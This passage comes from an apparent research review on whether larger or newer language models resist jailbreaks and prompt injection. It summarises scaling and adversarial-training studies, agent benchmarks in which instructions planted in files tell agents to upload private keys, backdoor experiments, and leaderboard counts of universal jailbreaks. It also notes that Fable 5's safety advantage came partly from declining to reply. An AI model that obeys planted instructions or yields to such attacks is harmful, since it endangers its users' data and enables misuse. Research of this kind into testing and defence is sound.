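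Researchers can also inspect and alter a model's internal state as it works. Wu and Shi (2026) did this with Gemma 4 12B in *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*. The model read about a doctor who discovered that a colleague was billing an insurer for services he never provided. When the doctor reported the fraud, the model rated a desire to harm the colleague as a less likely motive than human readers did. The researchers then added a pattern of internal activity that they had found when the model processed texts about people with harmful motives. With the right amount added, the model's average rating of that motive matched the human average.

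This kind of access strengthens the case against relying on capability to prevent exploitation. An attacker with a copy of a model can use it to find inputs that exploit the model, as Chen and colleagues' program did. A person of similar ability would not face such an attack. But if a company keeps its model private, outsiders don't have this access, and the company's own researchers can use it to look for weaknesses first.

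### Whether people evolved to check what they hear

Some psychologists think people are harder to deceive than the studies of bias suggest. Sperber, Clément and colleagues, in *Epistemic Vigilance*, argue that people have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation. People depend heavily on what others tell them, but a speaker may gain by misleading a listener. If listening usually did people more harm than good, they would have had reason to stop, and communication would not have remained useful. Listeners must therefore have ways to filter what they hear.

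*How Gullible Are We?* (Mercier, 2017) reviews the experiments and concludes that people are not strongly gullible. People compare a message with what they already believe, and trust a source more if it seems competent and well-meaning. Like the interruption reflex, these checks are compatible with the first premise if nearly everyone has them. They are a bigger problem for the third premise, because language models do not share people's evolutionary history and could lack protection that even the least able people have.

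In *The evolution of testimony*, the philosopher Kourken Michaelian disputes the evolutionary argument, drawing on research into how people detect lies and how animals signal to one another. He thinks communication is reliable mostly because speakers are honest, and much less because listeners are vigilant. Sperber (2013) replies in *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant* that speakers are honest largely because listeners would otherwise catch them. In Traditions of Conflict's *Book Review* of Mercier's *Not Born Yesterday*, the reviewer agrees that other writers have exaggerated how gullible people are, but doubts that vigilance makes deception rare or unsuccessful.

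Neither Michaelian's view nor Sperber's is reassuring about models. If Michaelian is right, people are mostly safe because they mostly deal with honest speakers, which doesn't help a model facing an attacker. If Sperber is right, honesty depends on listeners who can catch liars and hold the lies against them. Someone who lies to a chatbot that forgets each conversation has much less to fear, unless the company keeps records and bans people.

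### What human text passes on

Language models learn from text written by people who check sources but also fall for tricks, so they might pick up the checks, the weaknesses or both. *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found some of these checks in models. In a guessing game, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet adjusted their answers less after getting another player's advice than after secretly seeing that player's real answer. People do the same, presumably because advice may be self-serving.

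The researchers also had models judge recommendations from speakers who differed in how close they were to the listener and how much they would earn. The judgements of models without extended reasoning correlated with people's at above 0.9, while those of reasoning models correlated somewhat less, at 0.64 to 0.87.

The checks were much less evident when the models judged 300 real sponsored adverts from YouTube videos. Their judgements correlated at less than 0.2 with a mathematical model of how a rational listener would discount a biased speaker. People might not have done better. But reminding the models to consider the speakers' intentions and incentives made them follow the mathematical model more closely, so they had some relevant ability that they weren't using.

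In the guessing game, written reasoning made the models more responsive to the other player. In three of four cases, they moved more than 60% of the way to the other player's answer, while people moved 34% of the way after advice and 37% after spying.

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, found a weakness that models appear to have inherited from people. People tend to find research more convincing when it includes equations or technical terms, even irrelevant ones. Pradhan and Goley showed models a work discussion in which four sources disagreed about a number, such as the share of customers a company keeps. One source sometimes gave an impossibly precise result from a sample of 2,400, with a margin of error spanning 0.06 percentage points when a realistic span would be about 3.5 points.

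Claude Opus 4.5 found the error every time it was asked to review that claim by itself. In the discussion, impossible statistics increased a source's influence about 74% as much as valid ones did, averaged across six models and three topics. In one case, the other sources gave around 82% and the doubtful source gave 49%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the doubtful source's precision suspicious, then estimated 52–55%.

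Pradhan and Goley say that people, by contrast, stop trusting precise numbers once they recognize that the precision is impossible. They also gave the models a checklist of the exact errors to look for, and conclude that it either made them sceptical of everything or didn't help. That conclusion slightly understates how much the checklist helped Opus 4.5, whose reliance on the impossible statistics fell about twice as much as its reliance on the others.

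They also looked inside two other models for a signal that separated valid from impossible numbers. They found one when the models read a claim by itself, but hardly any when the models read the full discussion. A developer looking inside a model for warnings that it detected but did not act on might therefore find none.

Models may also be less suspicious than the people whose text they learned from. Wu and Shi asked Gemma to explain in its own words why an employee in another story acted as he did after learning that his colleagues had misled customers. A wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues appeared in at most 1% of Gemma's answers, compared with 8.5–16.3% of people's. When the story included a grudge, this motive appeared in 55–93% of Gemma's answers.

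This is only indirect evidence about manipulation, because judging a whistleblower kindly is different from trusting a fraudster. Wu and Shi's comparison with a version of Gemma from before its later training was also uninformative, so they could not tell whether the charitable judgments came from human text or from that later training. Still, a skilled attacker would try not to show an obvious grudge.

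These experiments suggest that models acquire much of human vigilance but often fail to use it in realistic settings. Greater capability may improve the knowledge that vigilance depends on. In *MotiveBench* (2025), for example, small models often gave superficial accounts of why people act, while the largest did best. It is a separate question whether larger models also apply that knowledge when someone is trying to mislead them.

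### Predictions for experiments on models

If greater ability does protect people, but adults differ too little in ability for the benefit to show, robustness should rise clearly across models that differ greatly in size but share the same training text and have no special defences. Finding no change in robustness across a hundredfold difference in size would be strong evidence against that explanation. If experience matters more than ability, as it might for children, adding examples of deception to the training text should help more than adding parameters.

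If models give in because training rewards agreement, changing those rewards should affect how often attacks succeed, even when capability stays the same. Two equally capable models from different companies could then differ more in robustness than a small and a large model from the same company. Claims of expertise should also work better than appeals to party loyalty, unless the attacker first assigns the model a party affiliation.

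If models fail to use judgement they already have, making them judge each suggestion separately should help, especially those with the best judgement. Robinson's team built a system in which one query assessed the suggested action and another chose an action without seeing the advice. The system raised the success rate under bad advice by 36 percentage points but lowered it under good advice by 17. The models tested were too similar in skill to show whether more capable ones gained more.

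If models inherit human weaknesses, tricks that work on people should keep working on larger models, even after developers train those models to ignore strings of odd characters. If models mainly inherit people's defenses against being tricked, both kinds of attack should succeed less often as models grow, even if developers don't train against either.

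## What model size and robustness training each contribute

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, by Nikolaus Howe and other researchers, mostly at FAR.AI, comes closest to testing whether a very large difference in size makes models harder to exploit. The researchers attacked models of many sizes from the same family, first without special defences and then after training each model against attacks.

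### Why the researchers used sorting tasks

Most of the experiments used classifiers, which sort text into two categories. Some separated spam from ordinary email, or favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones. Others determined whether two passwords matched, which of two words was longer, or which of two conversations showed a more helpful or more harmless assistant. The attacker added a short string to the text to make the model give the wrong answer.

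As in the spam-filter example, the added words do not change the right answer, so nobody has to judge whether the attack succeeded. With a chatbot, a person or another model has to decide whether each reply is harmful, and can get it wrong.

Very small classifiers can also do these tasks. The smallest, with 7.6 million parameters, sorted at least 98% of emails correctly before any attack, and the largest at least 99%. But small chatbots are much worse than large ones even without an attack. In a test of harmful requests, the smallest Qwen2.5 model refused only 55.6% before the attack, while one with 14 billion parameters refused 98.1%.

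The researchers defined the attack success rate as the share of texts that a model classified correctly before the attack and incorrectly after it. A large model therefore could not look more robust just because it made fewer mistakes before the attack.

### Size without robustness training

The main experiments used Pythia, a family of models trained on the same 300 billion tokens of text. The largest classifier had about 1,500 times as many parameters as the smallest.

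On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost 100% of the time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. Size gave no apparent protection when the task was comparing word lengths. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million.

The researchers also tested Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Larger models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and on judging harmlessness, but not on spam, and there was no clear pattern on judging helpfulness. Robustness differed less between sizes than in Pythia, partly because the range of sizes was narrower. The researchers suspect that the training text also mattered, since larger models had written much of it. If they are right, small Qwen2.5 models gained some robustness from this text that small Pythia models could not have gained from theirs.

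The film review results support the idea that a narrow range of ability can hide a real benefit. But the same 1,500-fold increase in model size did not improve robustness on the word-length task, so a developer could not have known in advance whether a bigger model would be safer.

Robustness also depends partly on chance. In their July 2024 post, Howe and colleagues took copies of Pythia models saved at different points in the last 3% of their initial training and turned each into a classifier. The copies had seen nearly the same text, yet their robustness varied a lot. These differences could outweigh the effect of doubling model size, and sometimes that of a tenfold increase. The researchers suggest that training can reach many solutions that work equally well on ordinary text, but only some of them resist attacks.

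### Training a model on its own mistakes

In the second half of the study, the researchers used adversarial training, which they repeated in rounds. Each round had three steps:

1. Attack the current model and add 200 attacked texts, with their correct labels, to a pool.
2. Draw 1,000 texts from this pool and from 20,000 ordinary texts. In the first round, 200 of the 1,000 are attacked texts, and from the fourth round on, 800 are.
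3. Train the model on these 1,000 texts and save a copy for testing.

The next round attacks the newly trained model, so the new examples target weaknesses it still has. When the pool is large enough to choose from, the procedure favours recent attacks and those the model handles worst. The search for an attack string also gets longer, from 8 steps in the first rounds to 64 by the end, because a weak attack soon stops finding strings that work.

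On several tasks, five rounds of robustness training, using only 1,000 attacked texts, cut the success rate of a 128-step attack from above 90% to below 20%. On film reviews, a 1,500-fold increase in model size had produced a similar drop, but against an attack of only 10 steps. With more rounds of training, the attack success rate fell below 5% for models of every size.

The training usually left accuracy on ordinary texts unchanged or improved it, so these models did not show the "robustness tax" that Gleave and McLean describe for image classifiers. But the string was always at the end of the text, where it may be unusually easy to learn to ignore.

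### Whether a larger model gains more from the same training

The answer depends on what "the same training" means. Suppose an attack succeeds 90% of the time on a small model and 50% of the time on a model ten times its size. The odds of success are then 9 to 1 on the small model and 1 to 1 on the large one. If each round of training divides those odds by three for both models, the small model needs four rounds to bring the success rate down to 10% (odds of 1 to 9), and the large model needs two.

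The large model therefore needs half as many examples. But each round on it takes about ten times as much computation, so the whole defence takes about five times as much. The large model's original training also took about ten times as much computation, if both models learned from the same text. As a share of original training, the defence therefore takes about half as much computation for the large model as for the small one.

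The real models behaved much like this. Larger ones reached a given level of robustness in fewer rounds but with more computation. Models of different sizes improved at similar rates, so those that started ahead stayed ahead but did not increase their lead. A large model therefore needs fewer examples to reach a target, but it does not seem to learn more from each one.

Howe and colleagues were more hopeful about size in 2024, when they reported that larger models levelled off at higher robustness, but they warned that small models might catch up with more training. In the later study, the smallest models had up to 60 rounds of training and also got below 5%.

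Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, used the public data from the later study to estimate how these costs grow. Canale set out the method before looking at the results, and measured what it took to bring the attack success rate on spam down to 10%. The models had from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters. If N is the number of parameters, the estimates are:

examples needed ∝ N^(−0.42)

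computation needed ∝ N^0.60

Defending a model ten times as large would take about 38% as many examples and four times as much computation. All the models were originally trained on the same text, so the computation for that training was proportional to model size. As a share of it, the computation for the defence fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

The 95% interval for the computation exponent is 0.42 to 0.78, but the main uncertainty comes from how the models were compared. To spend similar amounts of computation on every size, Howe and his co-authors gave the smaller models more rounds and strengthened the attack more slowly. Canale notes that this probably made small models seem to need more computation to defend than they do, which would overstate the benefit of size. The four smallest models had the same schedule, but the interval for their estimate,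 −0.37 to 0.87, is too wide to be useful.

If these results hold, a company with a fixed amount of computation for defence would get more robustness by using it on a small model, while a company that always spends 1% of its training budget on defence would get more robustness with a large one.

### New attacks

Defenders rarely know exactly what the next attack will look like, so the researchers tested how well robustness training carried over when the attack changed. They trained Pythia models against attack strings at the end of a text, then moved the string. When they put it nine tenths of the way through, larger models kept most of their new robustness, while small ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. When they put it at the beginning, no size of model was reliably protected. They ran that last test only once for each size, but moving the string is a small change compared with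 what a real attacker could try.

The results differed when models were trained against one search method and tested against another. Training against the strongest attack also protected models against a weaker one, by about the same amount at every model size. Training against the weaker attack, which used strings of random words, helped small models more. The strong attack's success rate on them fell from above 95% to below 75%, while larger models improved less. The researchers suspect that small models benefit from learning a simple rule, such as treating an odd ending as suspicious, while larger ones need training on more sophisticated attacks.

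The 2024 post reported instead that only larger models carried over what they learned from random strings. It used a much shorter version of the strong attack, which may explain the disagreement. Training against random strings was a poor defence. In Canale's reanalysis, it did not bring the strong attack's success rate down to 10% at any model size, and the lowest rates were 15–35%.

Larger models coped better with a slightly different attack, but their size did not protect them from a very different one. This matters because an attacker whose first method fails can look for another, as the attackers did against each defended Go program.

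A firm could ask the same question about its staff by giving everyone a course on fraud and comparing how much abler and less able employees improved. The studies of ability and bias described earlier do not answer this, because they did not train anyone. Someone who falls for fewer test emails than a colleague after the course may have started ahead, as the larger models often did. A fair trial would have to test people before and after the course, and include some kinds of fraud the course did not cover.

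### When attackers and defenders both spend more

On the spam task, an attack that used a millionth of a Pythia model's original training computation on each text succeeded about half the time. After adversarial training that used a hundred-thousandth of the original computation, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time. The attacker could make up some of that loss by searching longer for a string. The success rate rose smoothly with the length of the search, and there was no point at which the attack stopped working.

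To compare the two sides, Howe and his co-authors estimated how much computation an attacker needed per text to succeed 2% of the time, after different amounts of adversarial training. For a model of a given size, the relationship looks roughly like this:

attack cost = k × (defence cost)^s

On a graph with logarithmic scales, s is the slope of the line. If s were 1, doubling the defender's resources would force the attacker to double theirs. In every model studied, s was less than 1. For example, if s were 0.5, a defender who used four times the resources would only make the attacker use twice as many. The slope was even lower when the attack differed from the one used in training.

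But k rose with model size, so the attacker needed more resources for each unit of defence. The researchers conjecture that if this continues, attacking a large enough model will eventually take more resources than defending it. This is the study's most specific reason to expect future models to be more secure, and it depends on developers continuing to train against attacks.

The conjecture extrapolates far beyond the evidence. The adversarial training experiments used Pythia models of up to about 12 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion. They tested one defence against a few kinds of string added to the input, and the researchers point out that more efficient ways of finding training examples could change the slope.

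The comparison also sets the effort of attacking one text against the effort of defending a model on every text. An attacker who has to search again for each spam email repeats that effort many times, while the defender only has to defend the model once. But if the attacker finds a string that works on many emails, the attacker gains the advantage, because anyone can reuse the string without another search. The crossover point in the study is therefore not where attacks stop being worthwhile.

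### What image classifiers suggest about scale

Researchers have tried for longer to make image classifiers robust. Much of their work uses CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, such as horses and ships. The attacker can change every pixel, but only by about 3% of the full brightness range. Ordinary classifiers get nearly all the unaltered pictures right. The best robust classifiers got 44% of altered pictures right in early work on adversarial training, and 71% by 2023.

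Computation alone contributes little to robustness. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, adversarially trained 320 classifiers across a hundredfold range of computation. For the best results at each level of computation, accuracy on altered pictures rose in proportion to computation to the power of 0.01, so ten times as much computation would raise an accuracy of 60% to only about 61.4%. The choice of training method and the use of artificially generated pictures had large effects.

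Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used scale more efficiently. They varied the model size, the number of training pictures and the quality of those pictures, then fitted a formula for the model's loss, a measure of its error:

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β + E

N is the number of parameters and D the number of pictures. Increasing both shrinks the first two terms but leaves E unchanged. By choosing good combinations of the two, the researchers got 74% of altered pictures right, a record at the time. But their formula predicts that accuracy will level off at about 90%, even with unlimited perfect data. Matching human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 leading AI chips of the time.

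The researchers also showed people some of the altered pictures that had fooled their best model, and estimated from the answers that people would label only about 90% of all the altered pictures correctly. In roughly the other 10%, the changes had made the picture look like something else, so the original label no longer fit. Part of the apparent limit therefore comes from a flaw in the test. Adding a string to a spam email does not create this problem, which is another advantage of the text tasks.

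Adding ordinary training data seems to make models somewhat more robust, even without adversarial training. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that the average attack success rate on image models fell by about 3.2 percentage points for every tenfold increase in training images. By its formula, going from a million to a billion images would lower the rate from 36.6% to 27.1%. One model did about as well as others trained on far larger web datasets, so its design or training method may have made up for having less data.

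Training data and model size may also need to grow together. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) studied classifiers whose answers can be guaranteed not to change under small alterations to the input. Adding data helped less and less when the models stayed the same size.

These results are less encouraging than those from text, where adversarial training brought attack success below 5%. This is probably because the image attacker could change the whole picture, while the text attacker could only add a few words in a fixed place. Real attackers on a chatbot have more freedom than either.

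### Models that write their own answers

Most people worry about chatbots, but these are harder to compare fairly. When Howe and his co-authors attacked Qwen2.5 chatbots with harmful requests, the larger ones were consistently more robust. However, these models had already had safety training, unlike the classifiers. The researchers think size helped because larger models need fewer examples to learn from such training.

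An older result fits this explanation. According to Canale, among chatbots with 2.7 to 52 billion parameters, larger ones were harder to break if developers had trained them on human ratings, but chatbots without that training showed no such trend. However, Canale cites other tests, on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, that found no link between size and resistance to jailbreaks within a model family.

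Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, compared size and training more directly. They made 200 harmful requests, with up to ten tries at each, and used three kinds of attack. One searches for an added string using the model's internal calculations, one has another model rewrite the request after each failure, and one puts the request into a ready-made template. They tested Qwen2.5 models of three sizes, then kept the size fixed and followed a single model, Tulu 3, through the stages of its training:

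| Model | String search | Rewriting | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 81% | 97% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 73% | 97% | 94% |
| Tulu 3 (8 billion), before any later training | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| after training on example answers | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| after training on preferred answers | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| after reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 54% | 79% | 90% |

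A 14-fold increase in size protected Qwen2.5 somewhat against string searches but hardly against rewriting or templates, which need no access to the model's internals. Training on example answers protected Tulu 3 much more against all three attacks. Later training stages undid much of that protection without changing the model's size. A developer who tested only the finished model would not know that an earlier version had been much harder to exploit.

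Ehghaghi and colleagues also measured how much computation an attacker needed to succeed on half of the requests. From the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5 model, this rose 20-fold for string searches but only 2.8-fold for templates. The 20-fold figure overstates the added protection, because each step of the search takes computation roughly in proportion to the model's size. Computation would have risen about 14-fold even if the search had needed the same number of steps on both models.

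Other tests do not show a steady benefit from size. *JailBound* (2026) reports that attacks worked best on a middle-sized model in each of three families, Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5 and Gemma. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (2025) found that attacks using a model's internal calculations succeeded more often on larger models, the opposite of the Qwen2.5 result. The increase was smaller among GPT models, which the researchers attribute to stronger safety training.

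Larger models also did worse when researchers planted text in their reasoning. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) gave each model a harmless question and inserted a harmful one into its reasoning, written to look like the model's own thought. The smallest model in each family resisted best, mostly because the planted text distracted it least. This could be another case in which better understanding makes a model easier to attack, though an attacker can seldom write directly into a model's reasoning.

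### Defences against the wrong thing

Robustness training can fail against attacks it didn't prepare the model for. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested a version of Qwen3 4B with extra reinforcement learning for safety. Rewriting attacks succeeded on it 75% of the time, compared with 98% on the ordinary version. Templates worked almost as often as on the ordinary version, but string searches succeeded more often, 67% of the time compared with 36%.

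In a small experiment with planted backdoors, Canale also found that defence depended on knowing the threat. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. Defenders who knew the trigger could remove the backdoor from Qwen2.5 models of five sizes with 128 to 256 training examples. General safety training without that knowledge left the backdoor in place at four of the five sizes.

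The same experiment measured how much computation it took to correct other faults in models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Correcting false answers took about the same amount at every size. The computation needed to stop models from agreeing with users' mistaken views seemed to rise almost as fast as model size (an exponent of 0.89), but the estimate was too uncertain for Canale to draw a conclusion. All the tests offered a choice of two answers, so they may not predict how the models would behave in conversation.

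To make its training attacks more varied, OpenAI trained an attacker, GPT-Red, alongside defending models. Wallace and colleagues explain that fixed collections of attacks are too small, and models can learn to resist those attacks while remaining open to new ones. The attacker earns a reward when it exploits the defender, and the defender earns one when it resists and still finishes its user's task. Without the task requirement, a model could become secure by refusing to do anything.

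This is close to Howe's procedure, except that the attacker also learns. OpenAI has used increasingly strong attackers of this kind to train each of its main models since GPT-5.2, and describes GPT-5.6 as its most robust model yet against prompt injection. Each new model also differed from the last in other ways, so this record doesn't separate the effect of the training from that of greater capability.

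## Whether newer released models are harder to exploit

A company usually changes a model's size, training text, safety training and surrounding software between releases. Suppose an old assistant follows 40% of the instructions that attackers plant in web pages, and its replacement follows 10%. The replacement scores higher on exams, has had more safety training, and comes with a filter that scans each page before the model reads it. If the rate rises to 25% when testers switch the filter off, the filter accounts for 15 points of the 30-point improvement. The other 15 points could come from better understanding or from the extra safety training. Testing the two finished products cannot separate these causes because both changed at once, a problem researchers call confounding.

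Buyers can still compare releases to see which product is safer. If a more capable release is easier to exploit than its predecessor, that counts against the optimists' prediction, because its capability was not enough to protect it. A release that is harder to exploit is weaker evidence for the prediction, since the company may have defended it better.

### Agents that read planted instructions

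*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models as agents that typed commands into a computer to carry out tasks such as debugging a program. The researchers planted instructions, such as one to upload a private key, in files and other material that the agent would probably read. GPT-4o-mini judged whether the planted text had influenced what the agent did. An agent that only noticed or quoted the text did not count as compromised.

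Across 26,220 runs without added defences, attacks succeeded against the average model 19.6% of the time. Newer models did better in some families and worse in others:

| Developer | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku, 18.5% | Claude Haiku 4.5, 8.4% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5, 26.3% | GPT-5.4, 12.6% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 17.6% | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 41.9% |

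The two OpenAI models each faced 1,599 attacks. The numbers differed within the other pairs, so those comparisons are rougher.

GPT-5-Nano, a small version of GPT-5, was compromised in 8.4% of runs, less than a third of GPT-5's rate. GPT-5 often treated planted instructions as a legitimate part of the job and carried them out alongside its user's task. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, compared with 63.3% for GPT-5-Nano, so the smaller model may have been safer partly because it got less done. But a model could be as good at the tasks as GPT-5 without being as easy to exploit. GPT-5.4 performed equally well when there was no attack, and attacks succeeded on it about half as often.

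The size of OpenAI's improvement depends on the measure. The researchers also checked the computer for concrete traces of an attack, such as a stolen file or a changed password. By that measure, GPT-5 was compromised 25.8% of the time and GPT-5.4 19.6%, a gap of about 6 points instead of 14. When the researchers compared GPT-4o-mini's verdicts with people's, they found that it tended to miss successful attacks.

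Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rate, 3.2%, but only because many of its runs stopped early when they reached a spending limit.

Models with higher MMLU-Pro scores tended to be slightly harder to exploit (a correlation of −0.28). This correlation is based on only 16 models and leaves out GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from −0.68 to 0.25.

How often attacks succeed also depends on the software that runs the model. Nguyen and colleagues repeated 456 successful attacks in Claude Code and Codex CLI, two commercial coding tools, with the same model and task, and only 22.4% worked again. Some of these attacks would probably have failed on a second try in the original software too, because models behave differently from run to run. Even so, the rates in INFUSE are not a good guide to how often attacks succeed on finished products.

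### Three ways to count a success

Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, sent 250 prepared jailbreak prompts to each of seven freely available models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Attacks tended to succeed less often on larger models, but the rank correlation between size and attack success (−0.64) was not statistically significant, and they conclude that size did not predict robustness.

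The study is weak evidence that size makes no difference. With only seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be statistically significant. Five of the seven had between 7 and 9 billion parameters, so the study had little variation in size.

The more useful result is that the ranking depended a lot on how Niloy and Rahaman defined success. They had another copy of Phi-4, one of the models they tested, judge whether each reply was harmful, partly harmful or neither. They also used a simple program that counted a reply as a success if it had at least 50 characters and no phrase from a list of typical refusals.

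| Model | Harmful or partly harmful | Harmful only | No refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 62.0% | 8.8% | 39.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.8% | 1.2% | 39.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 29.2% | 1.2% | 22.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 26.0% | 2.0% | 18.4% |
| Phi-4 14B | 20.0% | 2.8% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.4% | 0.4% | 40.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 17.2% | 1.6% | 16.8% |

By the last measure, Llama 3.1 8B looks more than twice as easy to exploit as its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, mainly because the program missed any "I can't" written with a curly apostrophe. Its list of refusals contained only straight ones. At least 49 of the 102 apparent successes against Llama 3.1 were refusals of this kind. By Phi-4's judgements, the two models are about equally easy to exploit.

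Phi-4, the largest model, ranks third safest in the first column and second least safe in the next. It also graded its own replies. Niloy and Rahaman had not yet properly checked its judgements against those of people, and in a preliminary check, a person without special expertise rated far fewer replies as harmful than Phi-4 did.

### Three Anthropic models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested recent Anthropic models using a stricter standard for success. It had automated attackers try to get answers to 7,826 harmful requests, and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models from different companies agreed that the answer was harmful. Franco heads the AI Security Lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, which built HackAgent, the tool that ran the attacks. The lab therefore has some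 interest in the tool finding weaknesses, although it did not supply the judges.

The judges confirmed 1,315 failures for Opus 4.8, 620 for Fable 5 and 1,282 for Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.1. These totals are not comparable, because the first two models faced four kinds of attack and Fable 5.1 faced only two. In one of those two, the attacker kept rewriting its request in response to the model's replies. In the other, it sent a single persuasive message. The results for these two kinds of attack were:

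| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated rewriting | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| One persuasive message | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Both together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |

The newest model, Fable 5.1, therefore did worst overall, although Opus 4.8 did slightly worse when one or two judges' votes were enough. Fable 5 did best however many votes were required.

Fable 5.1 also faced a newer attacking model than the others did. Franco argues that a stronger attacker cannot explain the whole difference, because it should have raised the success of both kinds of attack by similar amounts. However, a newer model might write much better persuasive messages but gain less from repeated rewriting, where a weaker attacker can make up for poor writing with extra tries. Franco claims only that robustness fell, not by how much, and says that attacking Fable 5 again with the newer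 model would settle the matter.

Fable 5 gave no reply to 44% of the attempts, compared with 24% for Fable 5.1 and 9% for Opus 4.8. Among attempts that got a reply, repeated rewriting succeeded at similar rates (10.1% for Opus 4.8, 9.7% for Fable 5 and 12.1% for Fable 5.1). Franco concludes that much of Fable 5's advantage against this attack came from declining to answer. This still protects against misuse, since an attacker who gets no reply gets no harmful information, but it may inconvenience ordinary users if the model also ignores harmless requests. Against single persuasive messages, Fable 5 kept its lead even among attempts that got a reply.

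Newer models were harder to exploit in some ways and easier in others. On cybersecurity requests, attackers succeeded 9.24% of the time with Opus 4.8, 0.28% with Fable 5 and 1.17% with Fable 5.1. Between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the success rate of repeatedly rewriting requests that endanger children fell by almost half, while persuasion became far more effective on requests about economic crime. Changes in safety training could produce such an uneven pattern, but a general gain in understanding would not obviously do so.

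### Evidence of improvement

AISI's tests suggest that some systems have become much harder to break. In tests for biological misuse, experts took ten minutes to break one system and over seven hours to break another released six months later. They broke the first with a trick that was already public, but had to invent a new one for the second.

AISI does not name the two systems, and the increase may reflect their developers' different priorities as well as six months of progress. Davies says that among the latest models, his team could break one company's in about 30 minutes, while another's took about five hours.

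The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that Davies's team had recently got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. That is close to the seven hours that the stronger system withstood in the earlier test. But the earlier test concerned biological misuse, which has different safeguards from hacking, so we can't tell from these two times whether progress has continued.

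Prompt injection results have also improved. According to The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8 and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. All three figures come from Anthropic's documentation for Opus 5.

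The companies' own documents are hard to compare because they report different tests. VentureBeat notes that Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 on Gray Swan's tests and in 129 browser environments, while OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on an internal test of connectors, which link a model to outside services. If each company chooses its own test, one company's lower number may only mean that its test was easier.

Gray Swan has since launched a public tracker that puts models from several companies through the same tests, and the results suggest that a recent release date does little to guarantee that a model is hard to exploit. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best on prompt injection, with attacks succeeding within 15 tries 2.3% and 2.5% of the time, respectively. Anthropic's models were close behind. At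 the other extreme, attacks succeeded 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, and Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

FAR.AI found a similar spread in July 2026, when its leaderboard listed no universal jailbreaks for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol but cheap ones for two rival models. According to *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), the researchers collected more than 60 publicly documented techniques and tested each model with 1,000 random combinations of them and 500 expert-guided ones. They found 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 249 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of the 500 expert-guided combinations, 385 worked on Grok.

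Franco's count of 620 failures for Fable 5 is consistent with FAR.AI's result, because FAR.AI counted only attacks that work across most of a dangerous field, while Franco counted each harmful answer and included many milder subjects. No easy trick seems to work reliably on Fable 5 across a whole field, but the model still gives a harmful answer now and then.

### Why fixed attacks flatter a defended model

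INFUSE and the comparison of seven models both used attacks prepared in advance, as did the Gray Swan benchmark in Anthropic's results. Such tests are easy to repeat and can be run the same way for every model, but they tend to make a defended model look safer than it is.

Testers often collect attacks that worked on older models. Some rely on quirks of those models and would fail on almost any new one. A developer may also have trained the new model on similar attacks or built a filter that recognizes them. When old attacks stop working, real attackers will look for others, as the Go attackers did.

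In Franco's study, fixed templates that disguised a request, for instance by encoding it, succeeded in 0.17% of attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5. Each request had six templates, so at most about 1% of the requests worked with any of them on Opus 4.8. Repeated rewriting worked on 8.5%, partly because it involves more tries. Testing only the templates would have made both models seem almost perfectly secure.

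However, an attack can work without adapting. The single persuasive messages, written without feedback from the target, worked on Fable 5.1 nearly as often as repeated rewriting did.

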